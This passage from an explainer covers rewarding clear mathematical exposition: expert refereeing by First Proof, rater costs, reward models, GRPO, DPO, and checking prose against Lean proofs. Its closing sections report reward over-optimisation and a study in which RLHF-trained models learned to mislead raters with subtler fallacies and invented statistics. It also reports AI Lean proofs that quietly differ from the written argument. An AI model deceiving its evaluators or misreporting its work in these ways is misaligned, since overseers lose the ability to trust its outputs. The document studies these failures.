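A proof that skips a hard lemma could therefore fail under one standard and pass under the other. Both standards are reasonable for judging whether an approach works, but a model trained under the lenient one would have little incentive to explain the hard steps, where readers need the most help.

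Raters can also mark where they got lost. A student reading the short version of Euclid's step might underline "a prime factor that is missing from the list", so the developer knows what to fix. First Proof's referees wrote reports and also left such comments in the text. Raters spend most of their time reading, so giving both a comparison and a few marks should take them little longer than giving either one.

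Marks can still mislead, because readers often get confused later than the passage that caused the confusion. One First Proof solution introduced the word "admissible" and used it extensively without defining it, so a reader might mark any of the later sentences. Raters also can't mark a figure or an overview that isn't there, so they need a separate place to say what is missing.

### How First Proof graded exposition

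First Proof began without formal grading. In the first batch, in February 2026, mathematicians discussed AI solutions on a message board. Harvard Department of Mathematics' *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* recounts that the organisers found some of those solutions nearly impossible to vet. For the second batch they recruited 30 expert referees and asked them to give the greatest weight to correctness, then to assess novelty and comment on exposition and citations. The editors combined the reports into one verdict per solution:

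| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that an author can readily correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but repairing it takes significant effort | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, the editors told them to imagine a competent mathematician fixing it. If they were so confident in the fix that nobody would need to review it, the error was minor.

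This scale barely measures clarity. The editors told referees to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. Three solutions to the first problem, in computability theory, all received that verdict. One was sometimes so pedantic that the referees struggled to follow its train of thought. Another was the best written of the four attempts, and perhaps slightly clearer than a typical human solution, but it left out important citations. A reward based on the verdicts would score those two equally. A referee called one of the five "essentially flawless" solutions "not well written".

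The written comments are much more useful for training. The referees repeatedly found that AI systems covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps, a fault Tao also describes. One solution included an explanation of why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. A referee called another solution's overview of its strategy misleading at best and possibly false, although the technical details were correct. Checking the proof's steps would not catch that mistake, because it affects only people who are trying to understand the argument.

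The referees sometimes disagreed about whether a proof worked, though less often than about whether it read well. One attempt at a problem on matroids relied on a supposed fact that does not appear in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They then debated whether the attempt deserved rejection or major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

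Discarding cases on which raters disagree can remove much of the data. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second batch into a test for software that looks for errors in proofs. It excluded one system whose proofs had too many errors and kept only the other solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of the original 39. This makes sense for a test of correctness, which needs dependable answers, but for clarity it could remove the texts that help some readers and confuse others.

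First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, a program that combines several models and checks their work, had solved nine of the ten problems, but about a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. The results support separate scoring, because a system can get much better at finding proofs and still explain many of them badly. They don't show how a student would have rated the same texts, because all the referees were experts.

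### What 10,000 comparisons would cost

Consider a hypothetical developer who wants 10,000 comparisons, each made by three experts who take an hour. That is 30,000 hours of work, or $3 million at $100 an hour. The total depends mostly on how long the texts are:

| What each expert compares | Hours per judgement | Total hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short passages | 0.25 | 7,500 | $750,000 |
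| Two explanations of moderate length | 1 | 30,000 | $3 million |
| Two research proofs of up to 12 pages | 10 | 300,000 | $30 million |
| Two proofs as long as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript | 140 | 4.2 million | $420 million |

The third row assumes five hours per proof, in line with the estimate for First Proof, whose systems could write at most 12 pages per problem. The last row scales that time up for a 166-page manuscript. Nobody would collect 10,000 comparisons of manuscripts that long, but even one comparison by three experts would cost about $42,000.

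First Proof's second batch produced at most 117 reports, and ProofRank checked its automatic judge against 90 human judgements. The hypothetical developer needs 30,000 judgements, more than 250 times as many as either. Fees for other mathematical work suggest that $100 an hour may be optimistic. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that mathematicians have sometimes received about $5,000 for contributing a single problem to an AI benchmark, a rate at which $3 million would pay for 600 problems.

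Writing the proofs costs much less than having experts read them. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at all ten problems in the third batch cost $36. If an expert charged $100 an hour and took five hours to read one attempt, that would cost $500.

Developers can save money by using fewer raters per comparison. Suppose one of two explanations really is better for the intended reader, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. The majority of three raters picks it with probability

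p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three raters judge the same comparison independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 65% of the time, so the extra raters help less when the comparison is close. It may be better to collect three times as many comparisons with one rater each.

Another option is to ask two raters first and call in the third only if they disagree. This always gives the same winner as asking all three. When p is 0.75, the first two agree 62.5% of the time, so 10,000 comparisons need an average of 23,750 judgements instead of 30,000. If each judgement takes an hour and raters are paid $100 an hour, that saves $625,000. The calculation assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If specialists all overlook the same missing step, they will agree with each other and the developer won't ask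 anyone else.

### What money cannot buy

In some fields, very few people can judge a proof. First Proof asked the people who contributed its problems to suggest referees, and it took several rounds of invitations to find three for each problem. If those 30 referees shared the 30,000 hours in the example equally, each would need 125 full working days. For the research proofs in the table's third row, each would need about five years. Higher fees might persuade more specialists to take part, but they cannot quickly produce new ones. One referee said that only the limited number of experts in the area could really understand a solution about von Neumann algebras, and that one of them would need between two days and a week to rewrite it.

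The shortage already affects proofs that nobody is using for training. Tao notes that a website devoted to Paul Erdős's problems has dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. For a substantial number of these, no expert has volunteered to verify the proof, and some of the submitters have said they aren't qualified to do so.

Experts also tend to forget what beginners find difficult, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. First Proof's referees complained that every solution to a problem in topology explained standard facts in more detail than necessary. Other topologists didn't need those explanations, but a student might have wanted them. Experts in one area can also be confused by material from another. One referee found a step of a geometry proof unclear, though it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A student who had just taken linear algebra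 might have followed it more easily. Developers can recruit students to find the gaps that experts miss, but they will need new students regularly, because people who read hundreds of explanations of the same subject stop being beginners.

Even people with similar expertise want different things. The referees of the topology problem disagreed about which of two solutions was closer to how mathematicians write. For a problem about lattices, one referee found a correct solution quite difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. Another thought the same solution was fairly routine to check but gave little insight. Majority voting could settle either disagreement for training, but it would also teach the model to ignore the minority's needs. If the same raters consistently want more motivation for the arguments, it is more useful to record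 this as a preference that future users can ask for.

### Who should choose and pay the raters

The choice of raters matters at least as much as who pays them, because a model trained on their judgements will learn what they like. An AI company that recruits its own raters can train them quickly and keep unreleased models confidential, but it can also unintentionally keep hiring people who like the way its models already write.

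First Proof partly separates these roles. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it unrestricted donations, and some of that money paid for the assessments, including what Abouzaid and colleagues call modest research funding for each referee. But the problem authors suggested the referees, and the editors and directors received none of the companies' money. The authors also agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. First Proof publishes the solutions and the referees' reports, so outsiders can check whether the verdicts seem fair.

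Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, describes discussions among the mathematicians who wrote problems for the second batch. She compares the risk of conflicts of interest to the risk when drug companies sponsor academics or design research trials. The group also debated whether to pay contributors. Mathematicians are used to doing such work for free because they see problems as belonging to the community, but Gilbert points out that the data is very valuable. Judgements of exposition are valuable too, and asking mathematicians to supply them for nothing would be hard to defend if a company then sold the improved model back to their universities. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

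Open review would let mathematicians volunteer as raters. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) proposes a public site where they can correct, simplify and explain AI-generated proofs. Trombetti argues that turning fifty pages of AI output into a transparent five-page argument is a real intellectual contribution, which the site should credit separately from generating or verifying the proof. Such a rewrite would be more informative for training than a score, because a developer could compare the two versions to see what the mathematician changed. But volunteers will work on the problems that interest them, and the unclaimed proofs on the Erdős site suggest that many other problems would get no attention.

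As a workable compromise for training, companies could pay into a fund and an independent group could choose the raters. That group should include students and teachers. If only leading researchers chose the raters, they might select people like themselves, and the model would learn to explain mathematics to leading researchers.

### What the AI companies have said

OpenAI has acknowledged using mathematicians' judgements, but to check whether proofs are correct rather than clear. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes the company's assessment of its answers to First Proof's first batch of problems. "Based on feedback from experts", it thought that at least five were probably correct, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later raised the figure to six. Outside mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them. Pachocki said that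 one of the models involved was still in training, but in the quoted statements OpenAI doesn't say that the experts' feedback was used in that training.

For the second batch, OpenAI supplied a prompt instructing ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to structure its proofs with careful lemmas and to meet the standards of rigour and scholarship in mathematical literature. This shows that the company wanted better exposition, but not how it trained the model to write, because a prompt only instructs a model that has already been trained.

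OpenAI has also involved experts in decisions about publication. In late October it claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe fundamental forces. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

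Anthropic donated money to First Proof and took part by entering Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, helped fund the third batch. None of this shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trains models on mathematicians' judgements of exposition. To settle the question, a company would have to disclose what it asked its raters and how it used their answers.

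## Turning judgements into a reward and training the model on it

Developers start the feedback loop with a language model they have already trained to follow instructions, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They then turn raters' judgements into scores and use these to train the model further. Lambert mentions data budgets of roughly $100,000 to $1 million, so the $3 million for 10,000 expert comparisons would be high even for this work.

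### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, r, for the whole text. They then adjust the model until its numbers fit the raters' choices, using the same Bradley–Terry model that researchers used to put mathematicians' opinions of proofs on a scale. Dividing the top and bottom of that formula by the first term, and writing r for the scores, gives

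P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the full version of Euclid's step a score of 2 and the short version a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73% of raters will prefer the full version.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the predictions match the data. For one comparison in which a rater preferred a to b, the loss is

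−log σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The loss is small if the reward model had given the winner a much higher score, and large if it had confidently favoured the loser:

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring text | Loss if the rater agrees | Loss if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

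If many raters compare the same two texts, the loss is lowest when the predicted percentage who prefer each text matches the actual percentage. For the six specialists who prefer the short version and the four students who prefer the full one, this happens when the short version's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The reward model would learn the same gap if all ten raters were students who found the two versions almost equally clear and split the same way. Without information about the intended reader, it can't distinguish versions that are almost equally clear to everyone from versions that suit different audiences.

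Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A reward model fitted to comparisons therefore has no fixed score above which an explanation is good. If all the explanations in the data were poor, it would give high scores to the least poor ones. Developers who need an absolute standard have to collect some scores as well as comparisons, as First Proof does.

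### Changing the model without changing it too much

With a reward model in place, developers could simply train the policy to get the highest score possible. But the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's writing changes, and training too hard on it leads to over-optimisation, in which the score rises while the explanations get worse. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

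average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the model as it was before this stage of training. The average is over the explanations that the policy writes. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over every text y that the model might write. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed. Developers choose β, the price of each unit of divergence.

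Suppose the starting model writes the full version of Euclid's step 20% of the time and the short version 80% of the time. The full version earns a reward of 1, the short version earns 0, and β is 1. If the policy doesn't change, its average reward is 0.2 and it pays no penalty. If it always writes the full version, its reward rises to 1, but the divergence is log 5, or about 1.61, so the objective falls to −0.61. The best policy writes the full version about 40% of the time, which makes the objective about 0.30. A lower price allows a bigger change:

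| β | How often the best policy writes the full version |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% |

These figures come from a general formula. The best policy gives each text a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

This kind of training therefore multiplies probabilities that the starting model already has. If an excellent explanation starts out a million times rarer than an ordinary one, and β is 1, it needs a score about 13.8 points higher to become equally common. In practice, the policy would probably never write it during training, so it would never be rewarded. For example, a model that almost never draws figures can't learn to draw them from rewards alone. Lambert says more generally that this kind of training needs a strong starting model. Developers can provide one by first training the model on good explanations written by people.

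The penalty also preserves bad habits. If the starting model explains routine algebra at length and hard steps too briefly, a high β will preserve that style along with the model's grammar and knowledge of mathematics.

Nobody can list every text a model might write, so developers use the texts it does write to estimate the divergence. They work with logarithms because the probability of any particular text is tiny. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives the example of a nine-word sentence from a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If all tokens were equally likely, and each word were one token, the sentence would have a probability of about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹. The natural logarithm of that number is about −93, which is easier to handle. The logarithm of a text's probability is also simple to calculate, because it is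 the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

### One step of training

Developers usually use policy-gradient methods to make the model more likely to produce high-scoring texts. These methods need a standard to compare each score against, because a score of 0.6 might be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for an easy one.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a method from 2024, compares several texts written in response to the same request. Suppose the policy writes four explanations of one step and the reward model scores them 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.4. Their distances from the mean are −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the average of the squares of those distances is 0.1, so the standard deviation is √0.1, or about 0.316. The advantage of each explanation is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

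| Reward | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −1.26 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | +1.26 |

The training procedure then changes the policy in the direction that increases

Σ Aᵢ log π(yᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of explanation yᵢ. As a simplified illustration, imagine a policy that can write only these four explanations, each with a probability of 25%. A small step might change the probabilities to 21.9%, 23.4%, 26.5% and 28.2%. The policy then writes new explanations, and the process repeats. The KL penalty pulls the probabilities back towards the starting model at the same time, and practical versions also limit how far a single batch can move them.

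Subtracting the mean means it doesn't matter that a reward model's scores have no fixed zero, because adding 100 to all four rewards would leave the advantages unchanged. But dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.54 produce the same advantages as the four in the table, although the differences are 20 times smaller and may just be errors by the reward model. The same problem arises where the specialists and students split six to four. The two explanations' scores differ by only 0.4, but in a group of two the higher-scoring one always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Training would therefore push the model towards the short version as strongly as if the raters had been unanimous. Developers can leave out the division, or skip groups with nearly equal scores.

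If all the rewards in a group are exactly equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### Rejection sampling, direct preference optimisation and rubrics

Some developers use simpler methods, such as rejection sampling, which Patel describes as generating several responses, keeping the best, and training the model on those as though people had written them. Rejection sampling works because choosing a good answer is much easier than writing one. In the example with four explanations, the developer would train the model on the one that scored 0.8 and discard the rest. GRPO makes fuller use of the same four texts because it also makes the worst ones less likely.

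Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Its inventors started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every response to a given request, so it disappears when one subtracts one reward from another. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

−log σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b))).

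This formula uses only probabilities that the policy or the starting model can supply, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without having it write anything new. Suppose DPO raises the probability of the full version from 20% to 40% and lowers that of the short version from 80% to 60%. With β at 1, the two logarithms are about 0.69 and −0.29. Their difference, 0.98, corresponds to a preference of about 73%. The two-stage method reached the same policy from a score gap of 1.

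DPO made preference training much more accessible, and Lambert calls it the first shift in how groups outside the big companies did this work. But its comparisons are usually fixed in advance, which is a drawback for training explanations. As the policy improves, it starts to make mistakes that the comparisons don't cover, such as writing an elegant overview that misdescribes the proof. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's new texts, so it can correct these mistakes if the reward model detects them. Developers can reduce DPO's disadvantage by collecting new comparisons and running it again.

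A reward can also come from a rubric. The developer writes a list of questions, a person or a model answers them for each explanation, and a weighted average of the answers becomes the reward. The developer can then see why an explanation scored badly, but the scores depend heavily on the weights. For example, a rubric might ask whether a proof defines its terms, gives an overview, cites its sources and justifies its hardest step. One proof does everything except justify the hardest step. Another justifies that step and defines its terms but does nothing else. With equal weights, the first proof scores 0.75 and the second 0.5, so the model would learn to leave the hardest step unjustified, the habit that First Proof's referees complained about most. If the hardest step counts three times as much as each of the other questions, the first proof scores 0.5 and the second 0.67.

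A rubric rewards only the qualities its questions cover. An explanation could satisfy all four questions and still be exhausting to read, so it makes sense to keep some overall comparisons as a check.

### Adding correctness or requiring it

So far the reward has measured only clarity. The obvious way to include correctness is to add the two together with weights. But a developer whose main goal is clearer writing might give clarity a weight of 0.8 and correctness 0.2, with disastrous results for Euclid's step. Suppose raters give the wrong version, which claims that the product plus 1 is always a new prime, the best score for clarity because it is short and memorable:

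| Version | Clarity | Correctness | Weighted sum | Reward with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| Full | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives the wrong version the higher score. The correctness gate in the last column gives an explanation its clarity score if it passes a correctness check and zero if it fails.

Giving correctness at least half the weight would fix this table without a gate. If the check can only return 0 or 1, no wrong explanation can then score higher than a right one. However, this doesn't help when every attempt is wrong, which will happen often with hard theorems. Suppose four wrong explanations have clarity scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Under a weighted sum, their advantages depend only on clarity and are the same as in the earlier example, so training would make the most readable wrong explanation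 more likely. With a gate, all four receive a reward of zero and the policy doesn't change.

The gate has its own weaknesses. A correct explanation that nobody can read gets a clarity score of zero, and so the same reward as a wrong one. Developers can avoid this by giving a fixed bonus to every explanation that passes, for example by making its reward 0.5 plus half its clarity score. Small errors are harder to deal with. A helpful explanation with one misplaced minus sign fails just as complete nonsense does, and if few explanations pass, the model has little to learn from.

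Still, a misplaced sign can be a serious error. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers because of a sign error in a central argument, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error also invalidated a construction that the other two papers had taken from the first. A gate that checked only each paper's own steps could have passed those two, so the gate also has to check the earlier results that a text relies on.

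The number of texts a check can cover also matters. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 of the October manuscripts in number theory and found that only one of those he considered relevant had been verified in Lean. A gate that required a Lean proof would have given the others no reward, however good they were. For texts without a Lean proof, developers need an expert or a verifier (a model trained to predict whether a written solution is correct), and both make mistakes.

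### A Lean proof does not check the prose

Even when an explanation comes with a Lean proof, the proof may be weak evidence that the explanation is correct. AI often translates the informal mathematics into Lean, as Chen and Jiang (2026) describe in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, and Lean can't detect a bad translation.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A gate that checked only whether the Lean version compiled would have passed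 the wrong proof and rewarded it for its clarity.

The same thing can happen with a correct proof. In another of their examples, the written argument first rewrites a matrix in a simpler form, but the Lean version works with the original matrix. Both arguments are correct, but a reader of the prose learns a different proof from the one Lean checked.

On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues released a paper that is mainly about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They found that the manuscript and the Lean version differ in at least two places.

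The first is an estimate for an operation that reverses differentiation in a particular direction. According to the manuscript, controlling m + 4 derivatives of the input is enough to control the first m derivatives of the output. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires control of m + 5 derivatives for the same kind of conclusion. The requirements differ because the proofs use different infinite sums.

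The second is a bound on the effect of pressure. The manuscript's bound depends on the size of the difference between two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. Neither bound obviously implies the other. The manuscript proves its bound using a published theorem about a class of operations called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about them.

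None of this shows that the manuscript is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether it is. The Lean proof establishes the theorem using its weaker estimate, so the stronger one doesn't seem necessary. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thought the code accurately reflected a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy.

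OpenAI's reply is plausible, but if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one, and not the one mathematicians have been struggling to read. They would have to check the 166-page manuscript in the ordinary way. Buzzard said at a meeting in London later that month that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

The mismatch is unsurprising, given how AI systems produce such code. The system uses the manuscript as a guide and keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. If a step in the manuscript is wrong or hard to formalise, the easiest way to succeed is to prove something else that leads to the same theorem. Bastounis and colleagues point out that Lean's acceptance never depends on preserving the original reasoning. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody would have to check that translation too.

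The headline claim can also be stronger than the formal statement. OpenAI's committee of physicists has released the Lean code for the Yang–Mills proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the Millennium problem specifically excludes unless further properties are proved. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, and others may judge the result more kindly, but his objection is to what the code proves rather than whether it compiles. He also notes that within hours other groups were using AI to write their own accounts of the proof from the code. A developer who wanted to reward the clearest of those accounts would first have to check whether each one described the code correctly.

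A better gate would check the prose against the Lean proof, claim by claim. The policy could name the Lean theorem that supports each important step, and a second model or an expert could compare the two statements. This would have caught the change from m + 4 to m + 5, although comparing whole arguments is harder than comparing statements. Checking by hand would also be slow. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that Hansen's team took two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy.

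AI could speed this up. When Bastounis and colleagues directed GPT-6 Astra to the two passages, it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. But they had told the model they were concerned about a mistranslation, which may have made it more likely to find one. A developer would need to test the same method on matching passages to see how often it reports differences that aren't there. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose, but that general result doesn't prevent someone from checking a particular proof.

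### Which paragraph earned the score

Lambert explains that training on existing text gives a model feedback on each token it predicts, while training on human preferences gives it feedback on the response as a whole. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an explanation receives the same advantage. If a proof with one brilliant paragraph, one that confuses everybody and 38 ordinary ones scores above average, training makes all 40 paragraphs more likely. The difficulty of working out which part deserves the reward is known as the credit assignment problem.

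Averaging over many explanations helps. A good way to introduce a lemma will appear more often in high-scoring texts than in low-scoring ones, so over time the model should use it more often. But longer texts make this slower. Suppose a text's score is the sum of independent, equally variable contributions from its paragraphs. With four paragraphs, the correlation between the quality of one paragraph and the total score is 0.5, and a developer would need about 16 scored texts to distinguish the connection from chance. With 100 paragraphs, the correlation is 0.1 and the number rises to about 400. If an expert takes several hours to score each text, 400 scores would take more than a thousand hours.

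Developers can instead score each paragraph separately, or use the marks that raters leave where they get lost. The training procedure can then reduce the probability of only the marked passage. But raters may mark a sentence because an earlier definition is missing, as with the word "admissible" in First Proof. Training on those marks would teach the model to avoid good sentences, when it should learn to add the definition several pages earlier.

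Comparing two texts that differ in only one place gives much more precise information. The short and full versions of Euclid's step are identical until the full one adds its reason. If raters prefer the full version, its tokens get an advantage of +1 and those of the short version get −1. Before the texts diverge, they have the same tokens in the same context, so the two adjustments cancel out. Training changes only what the model does after that point, where it either stops or gives a reason. Developers can create such pairs for a long proof by having the policy write several continuations from the same point, though raters must still know enough of the proof to judge which continuation helps.

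## When raters reward explanations that only seem good

The reward measures how good an explanation seems to raters, so training can make explanations seem better without helping anyone understand. For example, a student may find the wrong version of Euclid's step, in which the product plus 1 is always a new prime, clearer than the full version. If the developer rewards that choice, the model learns to write short, confident, false steps.

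The reward can be wrong because the reward model mispredicts what raters would like, or because raters like explanations that teach them nothing. Collecting more judgements can correct the reward model's predictions, but it doesn't help if the raters keep making the same mistake.

### When the score rises and the writing gets worse

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in a policy trained for a long time on an imperfect reward model. Paying people for enough judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human rater. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to its choices, trained a policy on the smaller models' scores, and compared those scores with the large model's.

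The small model's score kept rising. The simulated rater's score rose, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

R is the improvement over the starting model, and d measures how far the policy has moved from it. The number α reflects how much the policy gains early on, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The improvement peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the invented values α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

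| KL divergence | d | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 144 | 12 | 0.62 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 625 | 25 | −0.55 |

The policy performs best at a divergence of about 55. By 403 it is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. In real training the developer sees only the reward model's score, which may still be rising in the last row.

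Some of the shortfall is due to chance. If a reward model's score equals the true quality plus a random error, the texts with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favour. When quality and error follow bell curves of the same width, a text that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. But chance alone would only slow the improvement. Real quality eventually fell, so the policy had probably also moved towards texts that the reward model systematically overrates.

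Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall. In the invented example, cutting β by a tenth raises the peak by about a quarter. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not improve the result at any given distance from the starting model, so stopping training earlier would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their settings.

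Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for how much extra comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

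√min(K, log M),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of K and log M is smaller sets the limit. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which raises the limit by about 12%. For the developer who was paying $3 million for 10,000 expert comparisons, that 12% would cost another $27 million.

The formula also implies that someone with 10,000 comparisons has little reason to allow a divergence much above 9. That number doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues tested their rule on methods such as keeping the best of several texts, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same improvement.

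It is also hard to predict which reward model will keep working during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that generate their verdicts as text, warns that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons can be a poor guide to how well a model works in training, where the policy produces new texts that aren't in the set.

Collecting fresh judgements during training addresses this problem directly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the feedback loop four times, with a simulated rater judging the latest policy's texts in each round. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and adding the new judgements to the old ones, rather than replacing them, helped a great deal. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation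 remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

So fresh judgements can correct a reward model that mispredicts its raters, at least in simulation. But Wolf and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, treat the simulated rater as always right. If real students keep preferring the wrong version of Euclid's step, each new round of judgements will train the reward model to score that version higher more reliably.

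### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human raters on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct decisions.

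The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One reward model came from people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots' answers. For programming they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they used a simple imitation of how the students checked programs. Raters then judged the models' answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which:

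| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the answers hardly became more accurate. The raters in the first row had two answers to choose from and ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

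For the model trained on Chatbot Arena's preferences, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Raters make an error when they approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. Given that fall in accuracy, a 9.4-point rise in approval and a 7.4-point rise in errors, approved wrong answers must have risen by 9.3 points and approved right answers by 0.1, so practically all of the extra approval went to wrong answers.

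The raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain why they made more errors after training. The increase was also widespread, affecting between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up.

The trained model argued better for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and raters noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent and their fallacies were subtler. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable. In an argument about academic journals, it made up economic statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. The arguments became easier to follow but not more legible, because their errors were harder to notice.

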